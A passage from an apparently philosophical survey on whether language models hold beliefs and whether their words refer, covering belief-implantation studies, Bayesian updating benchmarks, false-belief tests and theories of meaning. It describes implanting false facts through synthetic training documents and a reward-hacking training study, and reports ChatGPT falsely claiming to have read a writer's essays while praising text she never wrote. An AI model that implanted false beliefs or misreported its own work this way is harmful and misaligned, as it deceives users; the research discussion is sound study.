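If beliefs form a connected pattern, changing one should change others. Kevin Meng and colleagues tested this in 2022 on GPT-J, now a very old model. As Chalmers describes it, they gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris". They then scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer output "Paris", and restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Some of the most important activations were in the middle layers, so the researchers adjusted the weights there until the model output "Rome".

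The edited model did more than repeat a new phrase, since it also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. But when someone typed "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "The Eiffel Tower". Anyone who believed that the tower was in Rome would believe that Rome had the tower, because these are the same fact. The edit seems to have changed how the model responded to the words "Eiffel Tower" more than what it took to be true of the tower.

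### How deeply models believe what researchers teach them

A better test of a belief is whether it affects tasks that never mention it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared putting the claim in the prompt, editing the model's weights much as Meng and colleagues had done, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true.

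They then tested whether the claim affected the model's responses to related requests. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend maintaining their equipment, since hotter ovens should wear out sooner. Models that had the claim in their prompt or had been trained on the documents usually answered as though it were true, but edited models mostly did not.

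The researchers also challenged the claims. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. They asked it to find the errors in a passage that took the claim for granted, and had another language model argue against the claim over four rounds. The model tended to abandon claims from the prompt but kept most of those from the invented documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-32B's reasoning mentioned that recipes commonly call for 350°F, but it still concluded that 450°F was best.

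The implausible claims were the exception. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law, not an inverse square law, used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimate of how easy it is to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage that stated the inverse cube law, it correctly said the law was false.

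This is roughly what a holist would expect, because the false law of gravity conflicts with much of what the model has learned about physics, whereas few other beliefs depend on another of the claims, that a particular golfer turned down a contract. But the difference may instead arise because the true law of gravity appears in far more of the model's original training text than the golfer's decision does. Researchers could test this by implanting a claim that contradicts a fact rarely written down but closely connected to many others. If that claim were as hard to implant as the false law of gravity, the connections between the model's beliefs would explain the difficulty.

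Slocum and colleagues also found some evidence that the model treated the implanted claims as suppositions, much as a student can solve a problem that begins "Suppose gravity followed an inverse cube law" without believing it. They trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, and these succeeded for most claims except the most plausible ones. One probe relied partly on features that are active when the model processes text about hypothetical situations. But that probe may also have picked up irrelevant quirks of the invented documents, such as how often they used words for surprise, so this evidence is weak.

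In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a single model believe any claim they put in a special part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about false claims and tested it on claims it had never seen. They counted a success when the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000.

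The low starting figure is misleading, because the original model often went along with the claims but said where it got them. It is sensible for a believer to keep track of a claim's source, and part of the training taught the model to stop doing so. The trained model also gave up its claims more easily than models like those of Slocum and colleagues when the user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. In a further round of training, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and they acknowledge that this makes the success rate harder to trust as a measure of belief.

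Implanted claims can also fail to change a model's behaviour as intended. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped the model could then learn to game tests without starting to misbehave in other ways, but the training did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

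### Changing an answer when the evidence changes

A connected set of beliefs should also respond to new evidence as a whole. Models are now good at revising their estimates in the right direction. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), researchers had a model estimate how likely a patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours, then gave it new information about the patient's breathing. Stronger evidence produced a larger revision in 99.93% of cases where the patient was getting worse and 97.58% where the patient was improving. Neutral or repeated information made little difference on average. But the model gave different weight to good and bad news of the same strength.

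Carrying a revision through to other beliefs is harder. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights. The larger models were better at working out a hidden quantity from a series of observations, but not reliably better at using it to predict what would happen next. This is like working out that a coin is biased towards heads and then giving even odds on the next toss.

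Suppose a model concludes that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, then learns that Tweety has a broken wing. *DERELAB* (2026) found that several models correctly classified updates of this kind as weakening the conclusion, yet said in the same answer that the conclusion still held. *DeltaLogic* (2026) found cruder problems in small models. When one premise of an argument changed, some kept their old answer and others switched to saying they couldn't tell.

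Reasoning seems to make a large difference to how well models revise their beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' revisions with those required by Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should shift a probability. In one task, models used experimental results to classify proteins that the researchers had invented for the test, so no model could have read about them. Without reasoning, models generally broke the rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities where possible and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answer even where no exact formula existed.

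A doctor who works out a risk with a calculator believes the result if she goes on to rely on it. In the same way, a model could believe a result it calculated with code, even if the code obeys Bayes' rule and the model does not, if it relies on that result when it turns to another task. *BayesBench* gives some reason to doubt that the models it covers do this.

### How much incoherence is too much?

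People's beliefs are sometimes incoherent too. When told about a politically active woman called Linda, many people judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Davidson required only that a thinker be largely consistent, so models shouldn't have to be more consistent than people are.

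That rules out some very strict tests. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate how likely a model took various claims to be, and checked whether the estimates obeyed four rules to within one part in a hundred million. No model's estimates did so for more than 0.206% of the pairs of claims on any subject. Nobody would expect a person to pass such a test either. Measuring how incoherent a set of probabilities is would be more useful. One method, which *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces to Mark Schervish and colleagues, uses the size of the guaranteed loss relative to the size of the bets. By that measure, a guaranteed loss of 20p on the bakery is much worse than a guaranteed loss of a penny on it.

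The kind of incoherence matters as well as the amount. Besides Qwen, Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for an item's three labels added up to 1.14 on average, though only one label could be correct. People make the same mistake when they judge several alternatives separately, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about those alternatives.

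Rejecting both a statement and its negation is more serious. If Karl denied both that it was raining and that it was not raining, and did the same with two sentences in every five, Davidson's interpreter would conclude that she had mistranslated his word for "not" or that he wasn't making judgements at all. Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation about as often. People disagree about many of the test items, but Qwen's probabilities were no more consistent where it was confident, so that disagreement doesn't excuse the inconsistency.

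Li and colleagues had turned off the model's reasoning, so it would be fairer to compare the model with a person who had to answer each question instantly. Holism therefore gives a reason to doubt that this model's instant reactions are judgements, and a much weaker reason to doubt that a model has beliefs when it can reason first. The evidence for beliefs would be stronger if a single model stayed coherent on many subjects at once and used the same probabilities when it advised people or wrote code. A model that succeeds only on questions about probability could simply know how to do probability exercises.

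Another check is to change the order of the evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) points out that if a model's stated probabilities are beliefs, rearranging the same evidence should not change them much. Filbry and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models gave evidence different weight depending on its position in the prompt. A juror may also remember the last witness best, but she would see it as a mistake if this had decided her verdict.

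### Telling what someone believes from what is so

A thinker with the concept of belief must be able to say what someone believes even when that person is wrong. In a *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), they put 13,000 questions to 24 models. The models they classed as newer, those from GPT-4o (May 2024) onward, judged whether statements were true or false with about 91% accuracy. But when a user said "I believe that…", these models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge the belief if it was false than if it was true, and older models were 38.6% less likely.

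Zou gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use. The right answer is 10%. ChatGPT instead explains that the idea is a myth.

Another of the study's results suggests that this wasn't a failure to understand that beliefs can be false. When the questions were about a third person, as in "Mary believes that…", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% if the belief was false. A model that didn't understand false belief should have had as much trouble with Mary's beliefs as with the user's. More likely, developers had trained these models to correct users' mistakes, and the models did so even when nobody had asked them to. Older models' accuracy fell by 15.5% in the questions about Mary, so they may really have found false beliefs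 confusing. None of these results come from current models, since even the newer models in the study came out well before today's.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep what someone believes separate from what is true. They told a model that Anna believes a cup is blue and that the cup is really red. It answered "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. They then copied small parts of the model's internal state from one such story into another while it was answering. Copying one part replaced the colour in the answer about equally well for both questions, so that part held a colour without recording whether it was Anna's belief or the cup's real colour. Copying a different part switched the answer between Anna's belief and the facts, using the colours already in the story.

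Models with about 3 billion weights could not reliably work out what a character believed from what the character had seen, while models with about 7 billion could. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of the states they found are beliefs. Their result concerns reality only within a story. The model has no access to the cup, and "the cup is red" is only a sentence in the prompt. The experiment shows that a model can track two versions of a story separately, which is necessary for understanding error, but it doesn't show that the model understands that its own version of the world might be wrong.

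Researchers used to worry that models passed such tests by taking shortcuts. In one older test, the correct answer was always that a character did not know something. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* points out that a model inclined to give that answer every time would get a perfect score, which could explain why one model did. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier findings that models were somewhat sensitive to what characters believed but did worse than people and failed after small changes to the story. People also make mistakes. They answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly in a set of tests that *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses.

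Models that reason before answering are harder to fool with altered stories, but can still be fooled. A small alteration can change the right answer. If someone moves a toy from one glass box to another, for example, a person who comes back into the room will see where it is. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), reasoning models got only two kinds of altered story completely wrong. In one case, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and gave the classic answer, which the alteration had made wrong. The researchers suggest that noticing the difference requires picturing the scene.

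Even perfect scores on false-belief tests would not show that a model has beliefs of its own. A detective's notebook can record that the butler thinks the safe is empty when it is full, but the notebook has no beliefs. Conversely, infants and chimpanzees seem to have beliefs, though it is doubtful whether they understand what a belief is. There is stronger evidence that language models can describe other people's mistakes than that they make mistakes in Davidson's sense.

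### The model or the character?

If you ask a chatbot to play a medieval doctor, it will tell you that bad air causes plague, but it hasn't changed its mind. The helpful assistant that normally answers may also be a character, which developers trained the model to play. If so, its statements about plague tell us what the assistant believes, just as the doctor's tell us what the doctor believes, and the model itself might have no view.

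*Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing for coherence by giving a model one role, such as that of a weather forecaster, and checking its probabilities within that role, because it isn't clear that they should agree across roles. This is sensible, since an actor doesn't contradict himself by playing a priest on Monday and an atheist on Tuesday. But an actor also has beliefs that he relies on in every part, such as where the edge of the stage is. Similarly, to play a medieval doctor well, a model has to avoid mentioning bacteria, so it must keep track of what the doctor doesn't know. Information that a model uses in this way, whatever its role, is the best candidate for a belief of its own.

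Slocum and colleagues' results fit this distinction. Claims from the prompt affected a model's answers until someone gave it a reason to drop them, as one would expect if it had been playing along. Most claims from the invented documents survived the same pressure. However, ordinary truth probes mostly classified both kinds of claim as true, so a probe may detect only what the model is treating as true for the moment.

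Asking the model what it really thinks doesn't show whether a belief belongs to the model or to a character it plays, because it could answer as a character who is being frank. A better experiment would compare a character who tells the truth with one who lies. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs are as useful to a deceiver as to an honest speaker, although they lead to different behaviour. Suppose researchers found a state that marks Paris as the capital of France and changed it to mark Lyon instead. If the honest character then said "Lyon", and the liar, who used to deny that Paris was the capital, began to deny that Lyon was, both characters would be using the same belief. We could then naturally say that the belief belonged to the model. If each character depended on separate states, any beliefs would belong to the characters, and we would have to ask Davidson's question about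 a connected pattern for each one.

### Catching its own mistakes

Reasoning models often write "Wait, that's not right" and change their answer. Davidson's man with the missing coin realised he had been wrong when he found his pocket empty. But models train on text in which people often write such sentences, so a model could write one because it has learned when they usually occur, without understanding that it had been wrong.

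The evidence so far is mixed on whether models correct their mistakes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, a model that had given a wrong answer and a justification for it reconsidered when someone asked for its reasoning, and reached the right conclusion. Slocum and colleagues found that once a model had settled on a view about an implanted claim early in its reasoning, it rarely reversed that view. In *DERELAB*, some models said that new evidence weakened a conclusion but still affirmed the conclusion instead of correcting it.

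A model's corrections are evidence that it allows for error only if they are selective. Some models change their answer whenever a user asks "Are you sure?", and a model that abandoned right answers as readily as wrong ones would only be deferring to the user. Researchers could test the effect of such phrases by inserting "Wait, that's not right" after both correct and incorrect steps in a model's reasoning. If the model then kept the correct steps and changed the incorrect ones, it would be checking the steps and not just following the phrase. Researchers could also prevent the model from writing any such phrase and see whether it still corrected itself.

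A more demanding test would use evidence that undercuts a reason, like the stone that could have made the rattle in the chimpanzee experiment. A model might answer a question based on one of two reports and then learn that one of the reporters was unreliable. It should lose confidence only if it had relied on that reporter. To show that it knew why it had held its view, it should also be able to say which report it had relied on, and changing its activations should confirm what it says.

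Even this would not settle the doubt raised about the chimpanzees, which may have been thinking only about food and containers. Researchers can test language models further by asking a model about its own beliefs and about other people's in the same words. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests whether models can tell when another person should change a belief in light of what she sees or hears, and an older test, Belief-R, checks whether models revise their own conclusions. Someone who understands error in general must be able to apply the idea to herself as well as to others. So a model that understood error should treat the same evidence the same way in both tests. When it finds that it was wrong, it should also withdraw whatever else it had concluded from the mistake.

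## Whether a language model's words refer to things it has never met

Even if a language model's states form a large and coherent pattern, something still has to connect them with Paris, bats or whatever else its sentences seem to be about. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that training on text alone cannot supply this connection.

### The octopus

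Two castaways on separate islands type messages to each other through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it notices which words tend to follow which, and eventually it can predict one castaway's replies. It cuts the cable and answers the other castaway itself. It handles small talk well. When she describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus replies that it sounds like a great idea, because that was the usual reply to similar news. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no idea what to say.

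Bender and Koller called the marks and sounds of a language its form, and took meaning to be a relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate. The octopus in their thought experiment has only ever had access to form. They concluded that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, however much data it is given.

The bear attack is the weaker part of the story, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, and a present-day chatbot would draw on that to give the castaway some sensible advice. But Bender and Koller could reply that an octopus that gave better advice still wouldn't know what a coconut is.

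Whether the octopus knows what a coconut is and whether its word "coconut" refers to coconuts are separate questions. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that a word can refer to something even if whoever produced it knows almost nothing about that thing.

### Borrowing the name "Peano"

Their example is Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. His message makes a false claim about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. So Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing Luke believes about him is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same sentence, the trail would not be about anybody.

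Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference using Kripke's account of names. Luke got the name "Peano" from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, and the ants did not. A language model gets the name from people too, through text they wrote about Peano. The marks in its training text have a history that connects them to the world, whether or not the model has access to that history.

Luke borrowed only one name, whereas a language model has to borrow its whole vocabulary. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine someone who borrows all his words. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably say that Izzy is talking about Peano. The example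 is a good reply to anyone who thinks a speaker must have seen or touched something to refer to it. It is less clear what we can conclude from it about models, because Izzy has a human brain and wants to leave the chamber.

Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that the argument from form fails and that we should ask whether a model belongs to the community of speakers who use "Peano" to refer to Peano. They see no decisive argument on either side.

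### The aardvark called Napoleon

One reason to doubt that a model belongs to a linguistic community is that borrowing a name seems to require an intention. Kripke wrote that the person who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very sophisticated, since small children use names successfully without thinking about reference or communities. They leave open whether a model could have such a simple intention.

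Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a language model can use a name to refer without intending to use it as other people do. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that language models have no mental states. He then separates learning a name from using it later. We usually say "Obama" automatically, without intending to use the name as other people do, and it still refers to Obama as long as we haven't decided to use it differently. Something has to tie our future use of a name to earlier use only when we first learn it. An intention does this in people, but Koch says that training does it in a language model, because developers build models to use words as they are used in the training text. He extends this conclusion from names to what he calls paradigm terms, which include words for natural kinds, such as "water".

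Kripke wanted to exclude people who knowingly change what a name refers to. A model without intentions can't do that, but a user can. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has an aardvark called Napoleon and asks what he should eat. If the chatbot recommends termites for Napoleon, the name in its answer surely refers to the aardvark, although nearly every "Napoleon" in its training text referred to the emperor. Koch can accept this, because he allows that a chatbot may also pick up a name's reference from a user, though only for that chat. But his account then requires the model to distinguish the two Napoleons, and its training doesn't guarantee that it will.

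### Externalism without human peculiarities

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) want to keep the externalist idea while dropping the parts that apply only to people. In their main example, a bank turns Lucie down for a mortgage after a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes 550 a judgement about her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's calculations, but they don't help because they are only arithmetic.

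The training is more informative. Developers gave the network millions of past cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and adjusted it until its scores were close to the assessors'. With different examples, the same program might have learned to predict people's favourite films. So it is natural to think that 550 concerns Lucie's credit because of how the network learned to produce such numbers.

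Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can use a name to denote the main causal source of the information it received under that name in training. Peano is presumably the main source of what people have written under the name "Peano", despite mistakes like Luke's, and this doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) rejects the whole externalist defence of chatbots. One of its objections is that many people share a name. Millions of men are called Muhammad, and if a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has read under that name, then a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer. Another objection is that effects do not in general represent their causes; sunburn, for example, isn't about the sun.

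### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own argument is short:

1. The words someone produces have a literal meaning only if the producer has the right intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these intentions or attitudes, even implicitly.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that meaning depends on intentions. In their example, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false, even though the other interpretation is available and would make it true. They also argue that only the speaker's intention could settle what the pronouns refer to in "Sita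 saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", where either woman could be wearing the glasses and the glasses could belong to either.

They extend the point to all words, because marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves. In Toronto, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, but in London it may be about a car, so a speaker has to latch on to one set of conventions.

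They don't think speakers have to reflect on conventions. Sita has one concept of the animal and another of the sports equipment. If her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about the animal. A child can have this kind of intention.

They give several reasons for denying them to language models. The tokens a model processes are often not words, so cutting up the text destroys information about which units have meanings. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has will be about tokens. A similar network could process proteins or the brain activity of a fish, and nothing in its vectors would indicate which. Finally, the program picks tokens partly at random, so a model can give contradictory answers to the same question, whereas Sita chooses among different ways of saying the same thing.

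The randomness is the weakest of these reasons. Developers can turn it off, and doing so would not change the mind of anyone who thinks the outputs are meaningless. The claim about training is an instance of the redescription fallacy, because a network may have to keep track of much besides tokens to predict them well.

Language models do receive text as tokens, which are not always whole words. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, mention that the software used with GPT-4 divides "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". But people don't receive speech already divided into words either. "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same, and the listener has to work out which words she has heard. So the important question is whether the model later recovers the words from the tokens.

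### Two kinds of bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that the string "bat" always gets the same vector, whether it stands for an animal or for sports equipment. If so, a model that outputs "bat" has no internal state that could make the word mean one rather than the other.

This is true only of the vector at the input. By the middle of the network, attention can make the vector for "bat" in a story about caves quite different from the one in a cricket report. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, by Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić, explains how training produces such differences. "Racket" appears near "tennis" and "serve" in some texts and near "din" and "banging" in others, and a model predicts these neighboring words better if it represents the two uses differently. Stone and Stojnić cite studies from 2019 and 2021 that found evidence of separate word senses in the vectors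 of BERT, an early language model.

BERT could use the words on both sides of "bat", whereas a chatbot's vector for a token depends only on that token and what came before it. If a chatbot's first words are "A bat", perhaps nothing has settled which kind of bat is meant, but usually the earlier conversation will have settled it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine asking a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and being told that a bat can. They say there is no fact about what "bat" means in that answer, but the question about flying mammals has already affected the model's vectors by the time it outputs the word. Similarly, the boxer's name may have a different vector in a conversation about a credit score than in one about boxing.

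Researchers could test whether these differences affect what the model writes. They could change its activations so that the vector for "bat" moved from the animal pattern to the cricket pattern, and let it continue the text. If it then mentioned willow and wickets instead of wings and caves, the state they had changed would be playing part of the role that a concept plays in Sita.

But the state would not yet play all of that role. Two groups of vectors show that a model distinguishes two uses of "bat", but not that either group is about animals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations, much as Putnam did about sentences, and using contextual vectors does not solve this problem. Something else, such as the history Koch describes, has to connect one group with animals.

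### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić reject the claim that words mean something only if the speaker intends them to. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but instead says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She has said something false and will lose the point, even though she didn't intend to use the word "rats", with its usual meaning or any other.

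Stone and Stojnić draw on psychologists' models of how people speak. The thought of a cat activates the word "cat" in a mental store of words, along with related words such as "dog" and "rat". The speaker normally says the most active word, which is occasionally the wrong one. They hold that a person has used whichever word this process selected, and that the word's meaning depends on its history in the language. "Racket" in the sense of tennis equipment goes back through French to Arabic, while "racket" in the sense of noise began in Middle English. Stone and Stojnić regard the name of an aardvark called Napoleon as a new word with an old spelling. That would explain why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about both the emperor and the aardvark.

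This account also gives the right result about Sita, which is that she said something false, because she selected the word for the animal. The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, because both take the meaning of "bat" to depend on which internal item led the speaker to say it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require that item to be a concept of the animal, while Stone and Stojnić require only that it descend from earlier uses of the word for the animal.

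The quiz contestant example supports Stone and Stojnić's view. She was thinking about cats, so if that thought fixed what her words meant, it would be hard to see why she should lose the point. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do hold that conventions limit what a speaker can mean by a word. This might explain why she failed to say anything about cats, but not how she said something about rats.

Stone and Stojnić's treatment of pronouns is more controversial. They discuss the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People tend to hear this as a mistake, as though "her" had to refer to Reagan, even when the speaker obviously meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić conclude that rules of language, not the speaker's intentions, determine who a pronoun refers to. When a sentence seems to allow more than one reading, as with the red glasses, they would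 say it has several possible structures, and that the rules fix the reading of each. But something must still determine which structure the speaker used. For a chatbot, this must be a fact about its processing, which nobody has yet identified.

### People who doubt that words refer

Baggio and Murphy object to Mandelkern and Linzen for nearly the opposite reason. They are internalists, who think that meaning depends on how the mind organises its concepts, and they doubt that causal histories explain much about language in general. The history of "Peano" may lead back to a man, but the histories of "democracy" and "love" don't lead back to any comparable object. A word's history also can't settle what "here" refers to when a chatbot uses it, since it isn't clear where a chatbot is.

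Baggio and Murphy add that people use words to refer to things, but that the words themselves do not refer. In one of their examples, John and James are hunting each other. We might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. Baggio and Murphy take both sentences to describe a single event, which cannot be both skilful and unskilful. They conclude that such descriptions reflect how people think more than how the world is. An externalist can answer that there were two chases, and that only James's was skilful.

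Baggio and Murphy want people to be able to criticize a chatbot's claims, for example by saying which parts of its biography of Peano are false. They therefore suggest that a chatbot's text can be *about* Peano, or about electrons, without the chatbot or its words referring to them. This concedes most of what matters to Mandelkern and Linzen. If a chatbot's sentence is false because of what electrons are like, the sentence is connected with electrons closely enough to be wrong about them.

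### Meaning from designers and authors

A bank's form letter has a meaning even though the computer that prints it intends nothing. The obvious explanation is that its meaning comes from people, since programmers decided which words would report which facts about a customer's account. The same explanation applies to the signs at a railway station. It even covers the word "you" in the letter, which refers to a customer the programmers have never met.

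Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's sentences can't get their meaning from its designers in this way. Nobody gave the chatbot a set of facts to put into words, and no designer decided what "those pieces" should refer to when the chatbot used the phrase in replying to a writer who wanted help with her essays. Koch's appeal to design avoids this problem because it requires only that developers built the model to use words as people do, not that they foresaw any particular sentence.

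In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald develop the idea that a model's words have derived meaning, which comes from the people who wrote the training text. Similarly, a photocopy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson's book means, even though the photocopier has no intentions. A model also produces new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald think its words can still inherit meaning because the model is sensitive to whether text would make sense to a speaker of the language.

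Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models are sensitive to what words mean. If the people who wrote the training text had used the same words and grammar with entirely different meanings, training would have produced the same model. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a model detects meaning. But externalists already accept that two identical speakers can mean different liquids by "water", so they can say that the words of two identical models can differ in meaning too.

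New names are harder to explain by copying. Stone and Stojnić report that Lederman and Mahowald describe a task in which GPT-4 had to invent a name for a historical figure and list facts about him. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though no earlier text had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the name can refer to him only if GPT-4 intended it to.

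Stone and Stojnić disagree. They think that if a friend playing the same game had Paul Barras in mind but muddled the history, her text would still be about Robespierre. That is doubtful, because we could say that the friend was talking about Barras and got the facts wrong, just as Kripke's student was talking about Gödel although her description fitted Schmidt. It would be more useful to ask GPT-4 where Marion Starlight was born. If it answered "Arras", Robespierre's birthplace, and correctly gave other facts it had not yet mentioned, it would be treating the new name as a name for him.

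Jumbly Grindrod argued in 2024 that much of this debate wrongly starts from theories of mental content. Philosophers could instead ask whether a model's outputs satisfy theories of linguistic meaning. One of these is Gareth Evans's account of naming practices, in which some people know the bearer of a name and others use the name by depending on those who do. A model might take part in the second way. Grindrod also applied Millikan's theory to words themselves. On both theories, a sentence can get its meaning from a language that already exists, even if the model that produced it has no mind.

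### What further training adds

In 2023, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière considered a model's internal states as well as its sentences. They described the vector grounding problem, which applies Harnad's problem about symbols to vectors. The problem is to explain what could make a model's vectors be about the world, apart from the interpretations of people who read its output. They distinguished several things that people call grounding, including links to the senses and to communication, and argued that this problem concerns reference.

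Mollo and Millière based their answer on functions, as teleosemantics does. They held that a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. But when people then rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, success also depends on the world outside the text. If a state carries information about Madrid, and training strengthens the state's influence because it leads to correct answers about Madrid, then its function involves Madrid. Mollo and Millière held that a model can have such a state without a camera or a body.

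A late stage of training could change what a state is about, even though pretraining had already produced the state, because functions can change. Feathers, for example, may first have kept animals warm, and natural selection later favoured them because they helped with flight.

A more serious difficulty is that people don't reward only truth. Stone and Stojnić cite research that found raters often prefer a convincing answer that agrees with a mistaken user to one that corrects the mistake. If training strengthened a state because it pleased the raters, its function may be to please. So the argument has to be made separately for each state. It is strongest where the raters checked the facts and would not have rewarded a false answer, however agreeable.

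### From a meaningful sentence to a thought

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She sent a link to one, and ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece". Later she asked whether it was really reading her work. It replied, "I am actually reading them—every word", and praised a description of Instagram that she had never written. Stone and Stojnić say that ChatGPT had not retrieved any of the essays.

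ChatGPT's sentences were meaningful, which is why Guinzburg could tell they were false. But it is hard to believe that ChatGPT had a thought about the quality of her essay, since nothing in the essay had affected its answer. Stone and Stojnić insist on this distinction. They argue that chatbots' sentences have meaning, but they don't claim that chatbots mean what they say or have minds.

Most arguments that chatbots' words have meaning or refer to things do not show that chatbots think about those things. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether a model itself refers to anything. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, so his argument can hardly show that they have beliefs. Grindrod argues that sentences can have meaning without a mind behind them. Davidson could accept all of this, because he allowed that a machine's sentences about dogs mean something to the people who read them.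 He denied only that this shows the machine is thinking about dogs.

Deference could still help explain what a model's thoughts are about, if there are other reasons to think it has any. Luke has a belief because of how he reasons and what he is prepared to say and do, and that belief is about Peano because of where he got the name. In the same way, a model's training text might determine that one of its beliefs is about Peano, but the text couldn't make a state of the model a belief.

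Three of the arguments bear on whether the model has thoughts. If GPT-4 had to intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, it had at least one attitude. If Mollo and Millière are right, some of a model's states represent things in the world, but those states may not be thoughts, since the kitchen robot's state also represents cups without being a thought about them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against implicit attitudes would count against thoughts even if sentences don't need intentions, but its most specific support is the claim about vectors, which is false of the later layers.

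Evidence about thoughts would therefore have to come from what produces the sentences. One test is to change the thing a sentence is supposed to be about. If Guinzburg had sent a link to a tax form and ChatGPT had called that stunning too, its praise would have had nothing to do with what she sent. A system that had opened the file would do better only if its verdict changed with the contents and it could point to the passages responsible. For facts learned in training, such as that Madrid is the capital of Spain, researchers would need to find the internal state that produces the sentence and show that feedback had strengthened it because it led to true answers. They could then alter that state and see whether the model also planned a visit to the Spanish parliament differently, even when the prompt didn't use the word "capital".

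## What sensing, acting and conversing add: robots and agents

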